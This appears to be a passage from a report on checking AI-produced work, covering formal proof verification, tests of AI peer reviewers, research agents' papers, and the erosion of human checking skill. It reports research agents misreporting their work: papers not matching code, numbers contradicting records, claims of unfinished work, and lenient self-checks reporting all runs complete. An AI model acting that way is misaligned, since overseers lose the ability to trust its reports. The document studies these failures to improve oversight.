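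*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that the communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. Reading it at 1,000 lines a day would take more than 46 years. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result with his own computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

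An author's reputation has no effect on whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof. But the kernel does not check whether the theorem in a file is the one its author claims to have proved. People have to confirm that themselves, and also that the proof uses no assumptions beyond the accepted axioms. They can do this by reading the theorem's statement, the definitions it depends on and a list of the axioms used, and leave the millions of lines of reasoning to the kernel.

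Almost nothing in a briefing on job training can be put in this form. A computer can recalculate a total or confirm that a quotation appears in a document, but no kernel can prove that a training programme raised wages. The department can still divide the work in the same way, giving computers every check that has a definite answer and saving people's time for the rest.

### AI reviewers

Language models can read a whole document critically, which a catalogue search cannot do. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large on 165 papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Each model scored every paper with no author affiliations, with prestigious ones and with obscure invented ones. The average scores barely changed. Qwen's average was 7.43 out of 10 without affiliations, 7.44 with prestigious ones and 7.38 with obscure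 ones.

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. The models caught 12.1% of them. Telling the models to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. The models gave rejected papers about the same scores as accepted ones, and half of their reviews of text-only papers described figures they had never seen.

A model that ignores authors' names may therefore still miss most errors. A reviewer that catches 12% of the errors in every paper is no more likely to catch a given error than a person who checks a random 15% of the paper and detects 80% of the errors there. The two models are older and weaker than today's best, so newer ones may catch many more errors. But newer models may also be more influenced by authors' names, since several other models favoured passages labelled as human-written when they judged Queneau's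 exercises.

AI reviewers can also trust other software too much. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. When a note falsely claimed that the code had a necessary safety check, the models' detection rate for real flaws was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes. When a note instead falsely claimed that a safety check was missing, the models often looked for it and found it, and their accuracy never fell significantly.

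This resembles an analyst who investigates the references a program flags but accepts the ones it passes. Liu and Gao found that instructions to be careful did not reliably help. Making the model verify each note in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model improved by about half as much, which could have been chance. A department that uses both a reference checker and an AI reviewer should probably let the reviewer finish before showing it the checker's results.

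### Looking behind the finished manuscript

When an AI system does the research as well as the writing, the finished paper may give little sign of what went wrong. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, gave each of nine AI agents 15 open research problems that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to their own papers. The agents could run experiments, search the internet and work without a time limit. They submitted 135 papers, with their code and records of what they had run.

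A language model graded the submissions against detailed criteria. None met all of them, and 114 failed the integrity test. In 90 submissions, the paper did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68, the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Someone who read only the paper could not have seen most of these mismatches.

The agents' own checks often didn't help. One agent left four planned experiments off the list it used to launch the runs. It then wrote a program to confirm that everything was complete, but the program used the same list, so it reported 41 out of 41 runs finished. Lee and colleagues examined the work records of 64 submissions by hand and found overly lenient self-checking in 58 of them.

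The figure of 114 depends on a strict standard, because a submission failed if it broke any integrity criterion. If passing 90% of the criteria had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21. The figure also depends on the grader, GPT-6 Astra, which was one of the nine agents and received the best scores. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) also had a model from a different company grade 30 of the submissions. It passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had, but ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

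Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers in 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support did appear in the files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run, so most were misattributed rather than strictly fabricated. Searching the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones, just as checking only that a reference's link opens would accept a link to a real but unrelated paper.

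The team built a program that looks for the experiment a number is supposed to describe. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But the program could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers, and people could trace most of the rest. When it doesn't certify a number, that is a reason for a person to check it, not evidence that the number is wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the sound numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

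An organisation that relies on AI research should therefore ask for the code and records along with the paper, and trace a random sample of the numbers to the runs that produced them. The analyst can check a cost estimate similarly by asking for the spreadsheet and recalculating a few figures from the original data.

### Keeping the skill to check

If automatic checkers do most of the checking, people may lose the ability to do it themselves. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) cite a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed instead.

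MIT News describes a similar decline among people who spent a month using AI to help detect false news. They became worse at this without AI, though roughly a quarter of them felt they were improving. Trattner notes that the study had no comparison group, so the later news items may have been harder to judge.

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show that a better checker can leave an organisation more exposed when the checker fails. As the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their numerical example, replacing a mediocre checker with an excellent one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. When the checker first fails, however, detection drops to 21.5% in the organisation with the excellent checker, compared with 75% in the one with the mediocre checker. These figures come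 from the model's assumptions rather than measurements, and the gap mostly closes as people retrain.

Retraining takes time, however, and the work continues meanwhile, so some professions require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and US nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licences active.

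A department could give its audit the same purpose by having staff check the 5% sample by hand, without the automatic checker. They would practise looking up references while measuring the checker's mistakes. If the checker broke down, the department would already know how many fakes its staff could catch without it. The practice would work better with planted fakes among the references, since people who see only genuine papers learn little about recognising invented ones.

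Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether people at companies that develop advanced AI understand the AI-produced work they are responsible for. AI already writes most new code at these companies. Independent auditors would select a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, work on it would stop until somebody could, and repeated failures would block the team's releases.

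Nobody has yet tested these audits in practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation, so the prospect of an audit might improve checking even in work that the auditors never select. The audits take up skilled auditors' and researchers' time, and cause delays when work stops.

A person can understand a piece of work without knowing whether it is true. If an auditor in the analyst's department asked her to explain the study behind the tenth reference, she could clearly explain its methods and results from the briefing alone, even though the study does not exist. The auditor should therefore ask her to open the paper first.
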